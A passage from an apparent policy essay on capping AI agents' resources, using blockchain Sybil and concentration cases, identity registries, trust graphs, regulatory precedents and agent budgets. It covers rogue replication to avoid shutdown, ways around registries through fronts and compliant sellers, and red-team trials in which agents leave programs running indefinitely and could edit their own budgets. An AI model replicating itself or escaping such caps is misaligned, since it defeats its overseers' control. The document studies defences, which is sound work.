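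Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake*, modeled how such limits affect the decision to split stake across identities. In one example, two identical participants stake equal amounts, and without a cap neither gains from a second identity. A cap of 0.8 units per identity makes splitting profitable. If one participant splits, it stakes 1.25 units under two identities while the other stakes 0.8. Zhang and Wang count this as an improvement because total stake and the number of identities both rise, although they acknowledge that separate identities may not have separate owners. But control of the stake is more concentrated, because one of the two participants now holds 61 percent of it, up from 50, at least until the other splits too.

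### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting limits large holders gradually instead of at a fixed point. In the version that the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl popularized, *v* votes cost *v*² credits. On a blockchain, this usually means that an account with *s* tokens gets √*s* votes. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* that the largest holder's share of the votes is always smaller under this rule than with one vote per token, and the smallest holder's is always larger. A holder's share rises if √*s* is less than the total number of tokens divided by the sum of all holders' square roots.

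Suppose one holder has 10,000 tokens and 100 others have 100 each. By this formula, accounts with fewer than about 331 tokens gain influence and larger ones lose it. The effect on the large holder depends entirely on how many accounts it uses:

| Voting rule | Large holder's votes | Everyone else's votes | Large holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Quadratic, large holder uses 1 account | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
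| Quadratic, large holder uses 100 accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Quadratic, large holder uses 10,000 accounts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

Splitting a holding equally among *n* accounts multiplies its votes by √*n*. With 100 accounts, the large holder has as much power as under ordinary voting, and with 10,000 it has far more. A rule meant to restrain large holders therefore favors whoever is most willing to create accounts. Splitting has the same effect in a variant that lets voters give their full weight to every proposal they support, because each account's weight is still the square root of its tokens. Kovalchuk and colleagues nevertheless write that this variant is not vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

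Motepalli and Jacobsen suggest similar weights for validators. Using stake data from ten blockchains, they calculated that square-root weights would improve measures of decentralization by an average of 51 percent, and logarithmic weights by 132 percent. These calculations assume that the set of validators stays the same. If validators could split their stake among several accounts, they would gain even more weight under the logarithm than under the square root. For example, dividing 10,000 tokens equally among 100 accounts multiplies their total weight by ten under the square root and by fifty under a plain logarithm.

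Quadratic voting can work when somebody already knows who the voters are. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank bills competing for money. Each legislator had 100 credits and could not register twice.

### Promises by the largest pools

GHash.IO, a Bitcoin mining pool run by the company CEX.IO, came close to half of Bitcoin's computing power in January 2014. Some miners left in response, and the company promised to take precautions against reaching 51 percent, but in June the pool briefly passed 50 percent. There was no evidence that it used its majority to attack the network, but people had linked the pool to double spending against a gambling site the year before. Many bitcoin owners were alarmed, and BitFury, a large mining company, withdrew some of its machines. In July, after a meeting with other companies and developers, GHash.IO promised to stay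 below 39.99 percent and to ask miners to move to other pools if it came near that limit.

The pool's share fell well below the limit in the following months, and the pool closed in 2016. The second promise probably did not cause the decline. The January promise had failed within six months, and nobody could have enforced the second, since a pool can mine under another name. The miners who left reduced the pool's share directly by taking their computing power with them.

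Lido, Ethereum's largest staking service, faced calls to limit its share in 2022, when it held nearly one third of all staked ETH. Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, argued that liquid staking services should stay below the consensus thresholds. Lido's token holders choose its operators, so above a threshold they could coordinate those operators to censor transactions or take profits from other validators, while risking deposits that mostly belong to other people. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, suggested a gentler mechanism, in which any pool with more than 15 percent of staked ETH would keep raising its fees until enough customers left.

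Opponents of a limit replied that people who wanted liquid staking would go to large exchanges if Lido turned them away, rather than run their own validators. At an exchange, one company holds all the keys, whereas Lido spreads its deposits among many operators. Opponents also argued that a limit on Lido alone would do nothing about a less scrupulous competitor. The token holders voted from June 24 to July 1, 2022, and 99.81 percent of the votes cast were against self-limitation. The voters had a financial interest in the result, because Lido's treasury receives part of the staking rewards and so earns more as Lido grows.

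In 2023 several much smaller rivals, including Rocket Pool, StakeWise and Stader Labs, pledged to stay below 22 percent of Ethereum's stake. Three services at that limit would hold 66 percent, just short of the two thirds needed to finalize blocks, so a fourth would have to join them. But two could still hold 44 percent and stop blocks from becoming final. The pledge did not constrain its signatories at the time, because Rocket Pool, the largest of them, had only about 3 percent.

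Lido later lost share to competitors anyway, which suggests the opponents were wrong if they thought one service had to win the whole market. They were partly right about where the stake would go, since Binance is now the second-largest staker.

### Steem

Steem, a blockchain for social media, had a kind of cap on the power of its block producers. Coin holders elected 20 main producers, called witnesses, who all had equal power regardless of their own wealth. Kwon and colleagues note that systems with elected producers can spread power evenly only if there is a Sybil cost, meaning an extra cost for one party to run several producers. Steem also let each account give its full weight to as many as 30 candidates, so a group with slightly more stake than its opponents could fill all 20 places.

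The company Steemit had mined about a fifth of all the coins when the Steem network began. It had promised to spend them on developing Steem and not to use them to elect witnesses. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company. The witnesses feared he would break the promise, so they changed the software to freeze the coins. On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked coins that their customers had deposited and voted for Sun's candidates, who replaced all 20 witnesses and lifted the freeze.

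Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after an outcry, but neither side could then win full control. On March 20, Sun's opponents launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept most users' balances but left out Steemit's. The fork ended Sun's power over users who moved to Hive, but not his power over Steem. In May, Steem's new witnesses took coins worth about $5 million from accounts belonging to his opponents.

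The coins that decided the March vote belonged to thousands of exchange customers, most of whom had probably never thought about witnesses, so a cap on each owner's coins would not have stopped the exchanges. A cap on the votes that any company could direct might have, but someone would have had to enforce it against the parties about to control the software. Even less stake has been enough to disrupt other systems with elected producers. Brünjes and colleagues report that at one point in 2018, producers backed by 2.2 percent of stakeholders could have halted EOS, a blockchain with 21 elected producers.

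### Ethereum Classic

Attackers with a temporary majority of the mining power rewrote the recent history of Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, in January 2019 and three more times in the summer of 2020. In the first 2020 attack, the attacker replaced more than 3,000 blocks. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that they rented the computing power for about $192,000 and double-spent coins worth $5.6 million.

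A limit on each miner's normal share would not have stopped the attacks on Ethereum Classic, because the attackers had no normal share. They rented machines from a marketplace for a few hours. Ethereum still used mining in 2020, and its equipment could also mine Ethereum Classic. A few percent of that equipment was enough to outpace all of the smaller network's miners. Anyone capping shares of Ethereum Classic's mining power would therefore have had to monitor a much larger pool of machines outside the network.

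Exchanges responded by making customers wait much longer before they could use a deposit. In October 2020 the developers also added a rule that made nodes resist a long branch that suddenly appeared and conflicted with blocks they had already accepted. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and many of its miners moved to Ethereum Classic, so renting a majority of that network's mining power became much more expensive.

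### Qubic's campaign on Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed for privacy. Qubic sold the Monero it mined and used the money to buy back its own tokens and pay its miners bonuses. This let it assemble a large share of Monero's computing power without owning the machines.

Monero hides who receives the reward for each block, so outsiders could not check the claim directly. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4 percent) to Qubic by combining patterns in the blocks, records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic published after each week ended. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed 50 percent in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week,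 so both sides could cite real figures, depending on the length of time they measured.

The campaign still did damage. Qubic used selfish mining, keeping new blocks secret for a time. Long rival branches became more common, and one in September replaced 18 blocks. But across the ten periods of sustained activity that Lee and Kim identified and the intervals between them, Qubic earned 4 percent less than it would have by mining honestly. Its blocks usually reached other miners late, so it lost nearly all ties that other miners decided. In that case, theory predicts that selfish mining pays only with more than one third of the mining power. Qubic's average share during the ten periods was 28.3 percent. It clearly beat honest mining in only two of them, both with a share above one third, and three other periods above that level brought no gain.

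Qubic may have had a motive other than mining income. Lee and Kim discuss the possibility of a "Goldfinger attack", named after the James Bond villain, in which the attacker profits from damage to the currency. Prices give little support to this. Monero's price fell by 1 percent between August 1 and October 17, and the price of Qubic's own token fell by 43 percent. But Qubic may have benefited from the publicity in ways that prices do not show.

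Monero users responded by monitoring Qubic's network, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic added encryption, then began leaving transactions out of the block templates it sent to miners. Lee and Kim could not establish how much the users' efforts affected the outcome. No rule, vote or fork ended Qubic's campaign. Qubic never had enough computing power to keep a majority, and it was still mining Monero in early November, after the researchers' measurements had ended.

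### Harm from a permitted share

All of these limits rest on the assumption that holders below them are fairly harmless. In 2026, Yang and colleagues studied an attack on staking pools that challenges this assumption, because it works with 20 percent of Ethereum's stake and uses ordinary features of the protocol.

Ethereum uses a random number to choose who will propose each block, and the proposers help to produce that number. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 turns, and each proposer mixes a value into the number when it publishes a block. Whoever has the last turn in an epoch can calculate the result of publishing and the result of staying silent, then pick the one it prefers. An attacker who controls the last three turns can choose among eight results. The attacker loses a block each time it stays silent, which limits how often this is worthwhile. Earlier researchers had found that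 an attacker with 20 percent of the stake could raise its share of blocks this way only to 20.68 percent, or to 20.96 percent if it also displaced other people's blocks.

Yang and colleagues instead trained a program to use the trick against a rival pool, even at some cost to the attacker. The attacker profits by borrowing the pool's token, selling it, and buying it back after the price falls. In simulations, successful attacks could earn eleven times as much as honest staking, which pays roughly 3 percent a year.

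The simulations' weakest assumption is that a pool's token will fall after poor performance as much as past data suggest. The correlation between a pool's returns and its token's price change over the next 180 days was 0.645 for Coinbase but only 0.176 for Rocket Pool, although both were among the three pools against which the bet was usually profitable. Traders might also react differently if they knew that an attacker had caused the poor results. Even so, every numerical limit that GHash.IO or Lido's rivals promised would have allowed a holder of this size. A cap on stake would also not cover the attacker's bet, which is in a different market.

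### What restrained large holders

| Limit | What it applied to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cardano's saturation point | Each pool | Operators opened more pools |
| Ethereum's 32 ETH maximum | Each validator | Operators ran thousands of validators |
| Quadratic voting | Each account | Splitting defeats it unless someone verifies the voters |
| Equal power for Steem's witnesses | Each witness | One group of voters replaced all 20 |
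| Steemit's promise not to vote | The company | The promise failed after a change of owner |
| GHash.IO's 39.99 percent | The pool operator | Share fell as miners left |
| 22 percent pledge by Lido's rivals | Each service | No signatory came near it |

None of the software limits in the table constrained controllers. The promises did apply to controllers, but only for as long as they chose to keep them, and the one large service that voted on whether to limit itself decided against it. Cardano's proposed pledge rule would be an exception among software limits, because splitting would not help an operator get around it. But it would work by letting influence grow with wealth, which a cap on AI agents is supposed to prevent.

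The main restraint on large holders was that others could leave. Miners left GHash.IO, Lido's customers turned to competitors, and Steem's users copied the whole system without Steemit's coins. Exchanges protected themselves from rented majorities by waiting longer before trusting a payment. Subsidies such as Solana's delegation programs have also had some effect. Sokoto and colleagues describe one program, which directs 1.9 percent of the stake, that rewards validators for using a second version of the network's software.

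Leaving reduces a large holder's power quickly only if the holder depends on resources that other people can take back. GHash.IO's miners could leave within minutes, while coins staked on Steem took 13 weeks to withdraw. An AI agent funded by its users is in a position like GHash.IO's, because the users can stop paying. An agent that has saved its own money, or whose owner has bought the chips it runs on, would keep those resources after everyone else left.

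## Tying agents to the people and firms behind them

Most of the limits built into blockchain software failed because they applied to pools, validators or accounts, and one owner could have many of them. Capping each controller instead would avoid that problem, but only if someone can tell which agents have the same controller. A registry does this by linking every agent to a legal owner. A personhood credential proves that a distinct human is behind an account without revealing who it is. Two other methods try to work without this information. A deposit gives each agent something to lose, and a trust graph limits how much participants risk on strangers, however many names the strangers use.

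| Method | Fact to verify | Verifier | Price of one more false identity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The owner's legal identity | A registrar or public agency | A shell company and someone to front it | The legal owner may not be the controller |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is a person with no other credential | An issuer, such as a government or a company that scans irises | A rented or stolen credential | People can sell or lend their credentials |
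| Deposit | That the agent has behaved well | Software, or a judge of disputes | Interest on the locked money | A rich controller can afford many deposits |
| Trust graph | Who trusts whom, and for how much | The participants | A few cents, but the identity brings no new trust | Attackers can behave well until others trust them |

### Registries of legal owners

In the registry that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent has its own cryptographic key, and a central directory lists the key with the agent's owner, role and reputation. The agent signs its messages with the secret half of the key, and recipients can check the signature against the public half and look up the owner. Agents created by other agents also need a registered owner. If a firm registers one trading agent, which starts ten helpers that each start ten more, the directory should list all 111 agents under the firm, and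 a cap would apply to their combined resources.

A signature proves only that the sender had the key. If an owner let a hundred unregistered agents share one key, they would all draw on the same allowance, so the cap would still hold. The danger is that one controller's agents could appear under many owners. Registering a company online in Britain costs £100, so a controller who wanted 34 percent of a resource under a 1 percent cap could set up 34 shell companies for £3,400. Since November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identities, which makes companies with the same director easy to connect. To stay hidden, the controller would have to find other people to serve as directors.

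Finance already links related companies through the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose public record names a company's parent if the parent includes the company in its consolidated accounts. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, wants to use it for agents. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes GLEIF's proposal for a verifiable version, which would show which organisation sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long. A registrar could then count the agents of a parent and its subsidiaries together. Two companies that belong to the same individual would still look unrelated, because an individual does not publish consolidated accounts.

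A registry also needs someone with the authority to run it. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does so for agents that people run on their own machines. The closest precedent they find is Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. The precedent applies only partly, because Let's Encrypt checks that someone controls a web address but doesn't verify that person's identity. Withdrawing an identity is also hard, because everyone who might rely on it has to be told that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works badly for long-running agents.

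### Credentials that prove personhood

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link what the person does with it at different services. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service but keeps the same one within a service, so a market can detect a second account without learning the holder's name. The credential could also show that an AI assistant acts for a real person.

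Credentials that give each person a separate pseudonym for each service would be enough to enforce a cap within one market, but not a cap on someone's total money or compute, because the pseudonyms are meant to stop anyone from adding up a person's activities across services. The credentials are also issued to people, but firms control many agents. A company with a thousand cooperative employees could use a thousand credentials, so the cap would also need a separate record of firms.

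World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known credential of this kind. A device photographs a person's irises, turns the image into a code and checks that the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled. The person can later prove to a website that they are enrolled without revealing anything else. The scan makes it hard to enrol twice, but it can't stop people from handing their credential to someone else. In May 2023, before the public launch, sellers in China were reportedly offering verified accounts for $30 or less. At that price, 34 credentials would cost about $1,000, less than the shell companies. An issuer could require a new face or iris check at every use, but an agent would be much less useful if its owner had to be scanned for every transaction.

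### Deposits

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put money in escrow before they accept high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The overseer does not need to identify the agent's owner.

For the same reason, deposits cannot enforce a cap by themselves. If every agent deposits $1,000 and money earns 4 percent interest, keeping 34 agents costs $1,360 a year in lost interest, whether they have one owner or 34, so a deposit, like a registration fee, creates no Sybil cost. A deposit could still support a registry if owners lost it for hiding common control, but only if the expected penalty exceeded the gain. If hiding an agent's owner is worth $10,000 and the registrar catches one offender in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000, which would shut out most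 honest small users.

Experience with slashing, the automatic destruction of deposits on blockchains, suggests that some offences are hard to penalise automatically. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) compares penalties on the largest proof-of-stake networks. These networks have no manager to judge a participant's conduct, so they have to define offences exactly and in advance. Only a few allow appeals, and some have no automatic penalties at all. Slashing works well when a participant signs contradictory votes, because the two signatures prove the offence. Hidden common ownership leaves no such evidence, and negligence is a matter of judgement. Alston and colleagues expect AI agents to need some discretion, and it is often difficult to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.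 An overseer could make that judgement, but would then have the power to confiscate money from anyone in the market.

### Limits on trust

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much an attacker's whole group can take at one time, without establishing who owns which agents. It allows a payment only if chains of unused trust between participants can carry it.

Suppose A and C are honest, and B is an attacker with four extra identities, B1 to B4. A trusts C for $50, and A and C each trust B for $10. B trusts each of its own identities for $1,000. A now wants to pay B3 $15 for some work. The direct chain from A through B can carry only $10, so the other $5 goes by way of C. (The money itself goes straight from A to B3. The chains only determine whether the payment is allowed.)

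| Trust link | Limit | Reserved for the payment | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| A to C | $50 | $5 | $45 |
| C to B | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| B to B3 | $1,000 | $15 | $985 |

If C then tries to pay B1 $8, the system rejects the payment because only $5 of trust into B's group is left. Any chain from an honest participant to the group must use the link from A to B or from C to B, so unresolved payments can never total more than $20. B could add 10,000 identities and trust each of them for a million dollars without changing either link. In general, the amount honest participants have at risk cannot exceed the sum of the limits on their links to the attacker's group.

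That sum changes when buyers give feedback. If A is satisfied, the system frees the reserved trust and adds a $15 link from A to B3, which raises the limit from $20 to $35. If A reports a fraud, the reserved trust disappears and the limit falls to $5. The link from A to C also shrinks to $45, although C did nothing wrong. A new seller can get its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee, and receives trust equal to the fee. At the prices Zhang and colleagues use, registering another identity costs between 3 and 13 cents, but an attacker gains nothing from it without new trust. An attacker can earn that trust by doing good work for a while and then start cheating.

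Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a trust network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. They treated five parts of the network as attackers and gave each up to 10,000 extra identities. The amount at risk stayed within the limit in every test. Under two simpler rules, which let reputation grow with the number or value of positive reviews, the amount at risk rose in proportion to the number of identities. The tests confirm that the theorem holds for the software, but they provide little evidence about how real attackers would behave.

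The more informative result is that AgentValve blocked many honest payments. Of 100 test payments of up to about $12, only 50 went through under the loosest settings, which allowed eight chains of up to ten links each. With at most one chain of two links, 13 went through. Of the 100, 44 would have failed under any settings because the network did not contain enough trust. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, almost all payments succeeded when the system could combine at least two chains of up to ten links. AgentValve may therefore work well in a mature market but exclude many honest participants from a young one. Approving a payment between parties with a direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents.

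Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest participants. They first buy from honest sellers and rate them well, which creates trust links from the buyers to those sellers. They then route payments to other participants over these links and falsely report fraud, which destroys the trust along the whole chain. In a worst-case network with chains of 16 links, the attackers destroyed $15 of trust between honest participants for every dollar they had paid to honest sellers. In the Ethereum network, the average never exceeded $3.60.

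Zhang and colleagues also mention SumUp, an earlier system that uses similar trust links to limit votes. SumUp is closer to a resource cap than AgentValve is. It would limit a group's influence according to how much outsiders trust the group, without needing a record of owners. Money would be harder to limit this way because an attacker can earn it in markets that do not use the system.

### Rules that add up human holdings

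Since long before AI agents existed, governments have tried to cap what people control rather than what is in their names. One of the more successful examples is in US commodity markets, where the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits speculative positions in futures on 25 commodities, including wheat and crude oil. In the month of delivery, the limit is at most a quarter of the estimated supply available for delivery. Traders must add together all the accounts they control and, with some exceptions, all those in which they own at least 10 percent. People who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one trader. These rules come close to capping the effective share, which is the combined share of all holders that would act together.

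The rule was tested in 1977, when the limit for soybeans was three million bushels per trader. Members of the Hunt family of Texas, including several of Nelson Bunker Hunt's children, together held more than 23 million. The CFTC sued, and in 1979 a federal appeals court agreed that the family had broken the limit by acting together. Splitting the position among relatives did not hide it, because brokers have to tell the regulator about large positions and the people behind them.

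The rule worked less well when a trader could move to another market. In August 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange told Amaranth, a hedge fund, to reduce its huge positions in natural gas. According to a Senate investigation, the fund did so but bought similar contracts on an electronic exchange that had no such limits, and its total position grew. The authorities knew who controlled the positions, but their limit covered only part of what the fund could buy. Congress later extended the CFTC's powers to such exchanges. Economists still disagree about how much position limits do to prevent manipulation or price swings, so there is better evidence that regulators can identify who controls a position than that limiting its size helps.

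India's land ceilings are a less encouraging precedent. From the 1950s to the 1970s, Indian states passed laws that limited how much farmland a person or family could own, so that the state could give the surplus to people with little or no land. Owners often had years of warning, and many transferred land to relatives, servants or other nominees, who held it in name only while the old owner kept the harvest. By the early 2000s the states had redistributed a little over five million acres, less than 2 percent of the country's farmland. Many of the laws also reduced the surplus by setting high ceilings and exempting plantations or religious trusts. India outlawed holding property through nominees in 1988, but the government had no working procedure for confiscating such property until 2016.

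West Bengal did much better. It has about 3 percent of India's farmland but accounted for roughly a fifth of the land redistributed. In the late 1960s its government worked with peasant organisations to find hidden holdings. Villagers knew who took the crop from each field, so they could identify owners by who received the income rather than by the name in the land register.

The main difference between the two cases is who kept the records. Futures exist only in the books of brokers and clearing houses, which can lose their licences if they do not report. Indian land records were often out of date, and the local officials who kept them could depend on the landowners. An AI agent that keeps its money at a bank is like the futures trader, but one that holds cryptocurrency or runs on its owner's chips is more like the Indian landowner, because no licensed intermediary has to report what it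 has.

### Borrowed names and agents without owners

A registry can hold accurate details of the wrong person. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean programmers get remote jobs. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and deceived more than 300 US companies. Chapman kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The employers had asked for identity documents, but the ones they received belonged to other people.

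An agent or its controller could use the same methods, and a willing front is even harder to detect than a stolen identity, because the person is real and will pass every check. One remedy is to make registered owners liable for whatever their agents do. Fronts would then want more money for the risk, although someone with no assets has little to lose. Another is to follow the profits, as the villagers in West Bengal did. If 34 supposedly independent owners all send their agents' earnings to one account, a registrar has good reason to count them together. A controller could escape this check by leaving the money with the agents, and an AI system that wanted compute or influence might not need to withdraw any.

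Some agents may have no lawful owner. An owner can die, or a company can dissolve, while its agent goes on earning money and paying for its own computing. Reid and colleagues also consider rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains compute and avoids being shut down. The copies' actions may still be traceable to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even if that organisation believes it has switched everything off. The rule that owners answer for agents created by their agents would formally make the organisation responsible for the copies, but an unauthorised copy is unlikely to register. A registry can only exclude unregistered agents, which requires sellers of compute and payment services to refuse unregistered customers. An agent can keep operating if a few sellers still serve it, or if it can pay a person to buy on its behalf.

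### Who controls the registrar

The main objection to this approach is that a cap meant to prevent concentrated power needs a powerful office to enforce it. Whoever controls the registry can invent owners for some agents and cut off others. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central infrastructure, and they warn that powerful people or a collective of agents could capture it, then disable the safeguards or turn them against others. They call for technical and social safeguards to keep the governors accountable, but leave the design open.

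One reply is to divide the work among several independent registrars. But if each can approve owners alone, the system is only as reliable as its worst registrar. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website security certificates, and created hundreds of false ones. Browsers accepted certificates from every approved company equally, so the false ones worked, and attackers used one to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran. Also, if seven registrars do not compare records, one person can register with all of them and hold 7 percent of a resource despite a 1 percent cap.

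A better arrangement requires several registrars to agree. With seven registrars and a rule that five must approve each owner, an attacker has to corrupt five to create a false identity, but only three to keep an honest newcomer out. If four approvals are enough, the attacker has to corrupt four to do either. Like the threshold that protects a bank's ledger, this rule assumes that the members are independent. This is more reasonable to assume here than in an open market of agents, because registrars would be few and well known, and governments could choose them from different countries and kinds of institution.

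The reply therefore answers much but not all of the objection. Seven registrars that all rely on passports have a common point of failure, because a government can issue a genuine passport in a false name and all seven will accept it. World ID avoids passports but depends on one company's scanners. The registrars would also have to share enough personal information to detect duplicates, which would give an intruder more places to steal it from.

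### Rules in force in late 2026

No major jurisdiction appears to require every AI agent to have a registered owner. China has gone furthest towards a common system. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three Chinese authorities issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the guidelines discuss research into registration platforms and digital identities for agents. Seven national standards followed on June 26. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that they include identity codes and aim at a unified identity framework for all agents. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* classifies them as "guiding technical documents", which are not binding. The standards also set out how agents identify themselves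 to one another, but this does not limit how many agents one company may have.

Estonia has drafted a register that would link an "agent code" to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent acts. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the first version let both people and companies register several agents each. The current draft starts with individuals only, who may register one agent each. This limit may not cap how many agents a person controls, because the draft apparently would not stop people from running others unregistered. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that agents would need authentication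 as strong as a national identity card. Without that, a thief could act in the owner's name. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline.

Even the US government has no common system for identifying its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying in August that federal agencies lacked one.

Most of the identity rules that affect agents today come from payments. Banks must verify their customers whether a person or a program operates the account. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Each agent is tied to a cardholder whom a bank has already identified. A bank could therefore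 add up what all of one customer's agents spend through it, but it would not see what they spend through other banks or from a cryptocurrency wallet.

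## Measuring and limiting what agents use

To enforce a resource cap, someone has to measure what agents use and stop them at the limit, even if there is a perfect record of who owns each agent. This can be done in four main places: the software that runs the agent, the account it pays from, the cloud provider that rents out computers, and the chip that does the calculations.

| Where the limit applies | Who reads the meter | What goes uncounted | What happens at the limit |
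|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The agent's owner or developer | Programs the agent leaves running; the owner's other agents | The software stops calling the model |
| Payment account or wallet | A bank, a wallet company or a program on a blockchain | Other accounts; what the seller does next | The payment fails |
| Cloud provider | The provider | Other providers; privately owned machines | The provider refuses or suspends service |
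| Chip (proposed) | Whoever issues the chip's licence | Chips without a meter; the purpose of the calculation | The chip stops working |

### Budgets in the agent's own software

Most owners who limit an agent do so to avoid a surprising bill. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that ran four research agents without a budget in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when a bill for $47,000 arrived. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that specifies its task, permitted tools, time limit, test of success and budget. The budget can set several limits at once, such as 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, ten web searches and $5. The contract ends when any one of these runs out.

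An agent can pass parts of its budget to sub-agents, but it cannot hand out more than it has. Suppose an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens has three workers, a researcher, an analyst and a writer. It keeps 10 percent in reserve and divides the other 90,000 according to how hard it expects each job to be. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the researcher gets 40,000 tokens, the analyst 30,000 and the writer 20,000. If the researcher finishes after using 28,000, the remaining 12,000 go back to the reserve, which then has 22,000 for any worker that runs short. The analyst can in turn start three assistants with 10,000 tokens each, or thirty with 1,000 each, but their combined budget cannot exceed 30,000.

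Within one contract, this solves the problem with capping each agent separately, because new agents divide the existing budget instead of adding to it. But an owner can start a second orchestrator and write a second contract for another 100,000 tokens, so a cap across contracts would still need a registry of owners.

An agent can also exceed the token limit in its contract, because the model provider reports the full number of tokens only after a call ends. The software can refuse the next call but cannot stop one partway through. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Limits on the number of calls or searches are exact, because the software can count each one before allowing it. Telling the model its budget helps, but earlier research that Ye and Tan cite found that models often exceed a tight budget when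 only their instructions set it.

Their largest experiment paired an agent that wrote code with one that tested it, on 70 programming problems. Under a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision. Without one, it had six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The small spread in the results implies that no run under a contract came near 50,000 tokens, so the token limit did not stop any of them. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds and reminders about the budget.

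In the second experiment, three agents shared 100,000 tokens to research each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the parts must not exceed the whole, which means only that the software never allotted more than the total. Agents could still exceed their parts, and the 56,000-token overrun happened in this experiment. In the third, which used 50 logic puzzles, the tightest limits on time and reasoning lowered the success rate from 86 to 70 percent. The time limits were also soft, and attempts under a ten-second limit took 12.5 seconds on average. In the fourth, contracts reduced token use by 23 percent on 24 crisis-communication tasks, with no detectable loss of quality.

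These results are good evidence that budgets prevent waste, but the experiments did not include agents that try to evade a budget. A budget of this kind also does not restrain the owner, who can raise it at any time.

### Runaway use in a two-week trial

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents use resources when few limits apply. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to chat channels, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them.

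In one test, a researcher who did not own the agents told two of them to keep replying to each other. They continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves, and during that time they designed a system for coordinating agents. In another test, the researcher asked an agent to keep updating a file and checking whether the file was out of date. The agent wrote two small programs that would run forever, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. A token budget would miss such programs because they run on the machine's processor without calling the model. Ending the agent's contract would not stop them unless the software also searched for programs the agent had left running.

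The agents also used up storage. Two of them agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher and kept a file for her that grew each time she wrote. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The attachments totaled about 100 megabytes and each agent had a 20-gigabyte disk, so a limit on disk space would not have prevented the failure.

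In all these cases the resources belonged to the agent's owner, but someone else decided how to use them. A meter would have attributed the use to the owner. So even with an accurate registry, a cap that counts resources by owner can count them against someone who doesn't control them.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and did not follow the software's own security advice. Some attempts to cause failures did not work. For example, when a researcher asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. Human supervision was also unreliable. Before the tests, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting it.

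The agents could also edit their own instructions. A budget limits an agent only if it is stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Accounts and wallets

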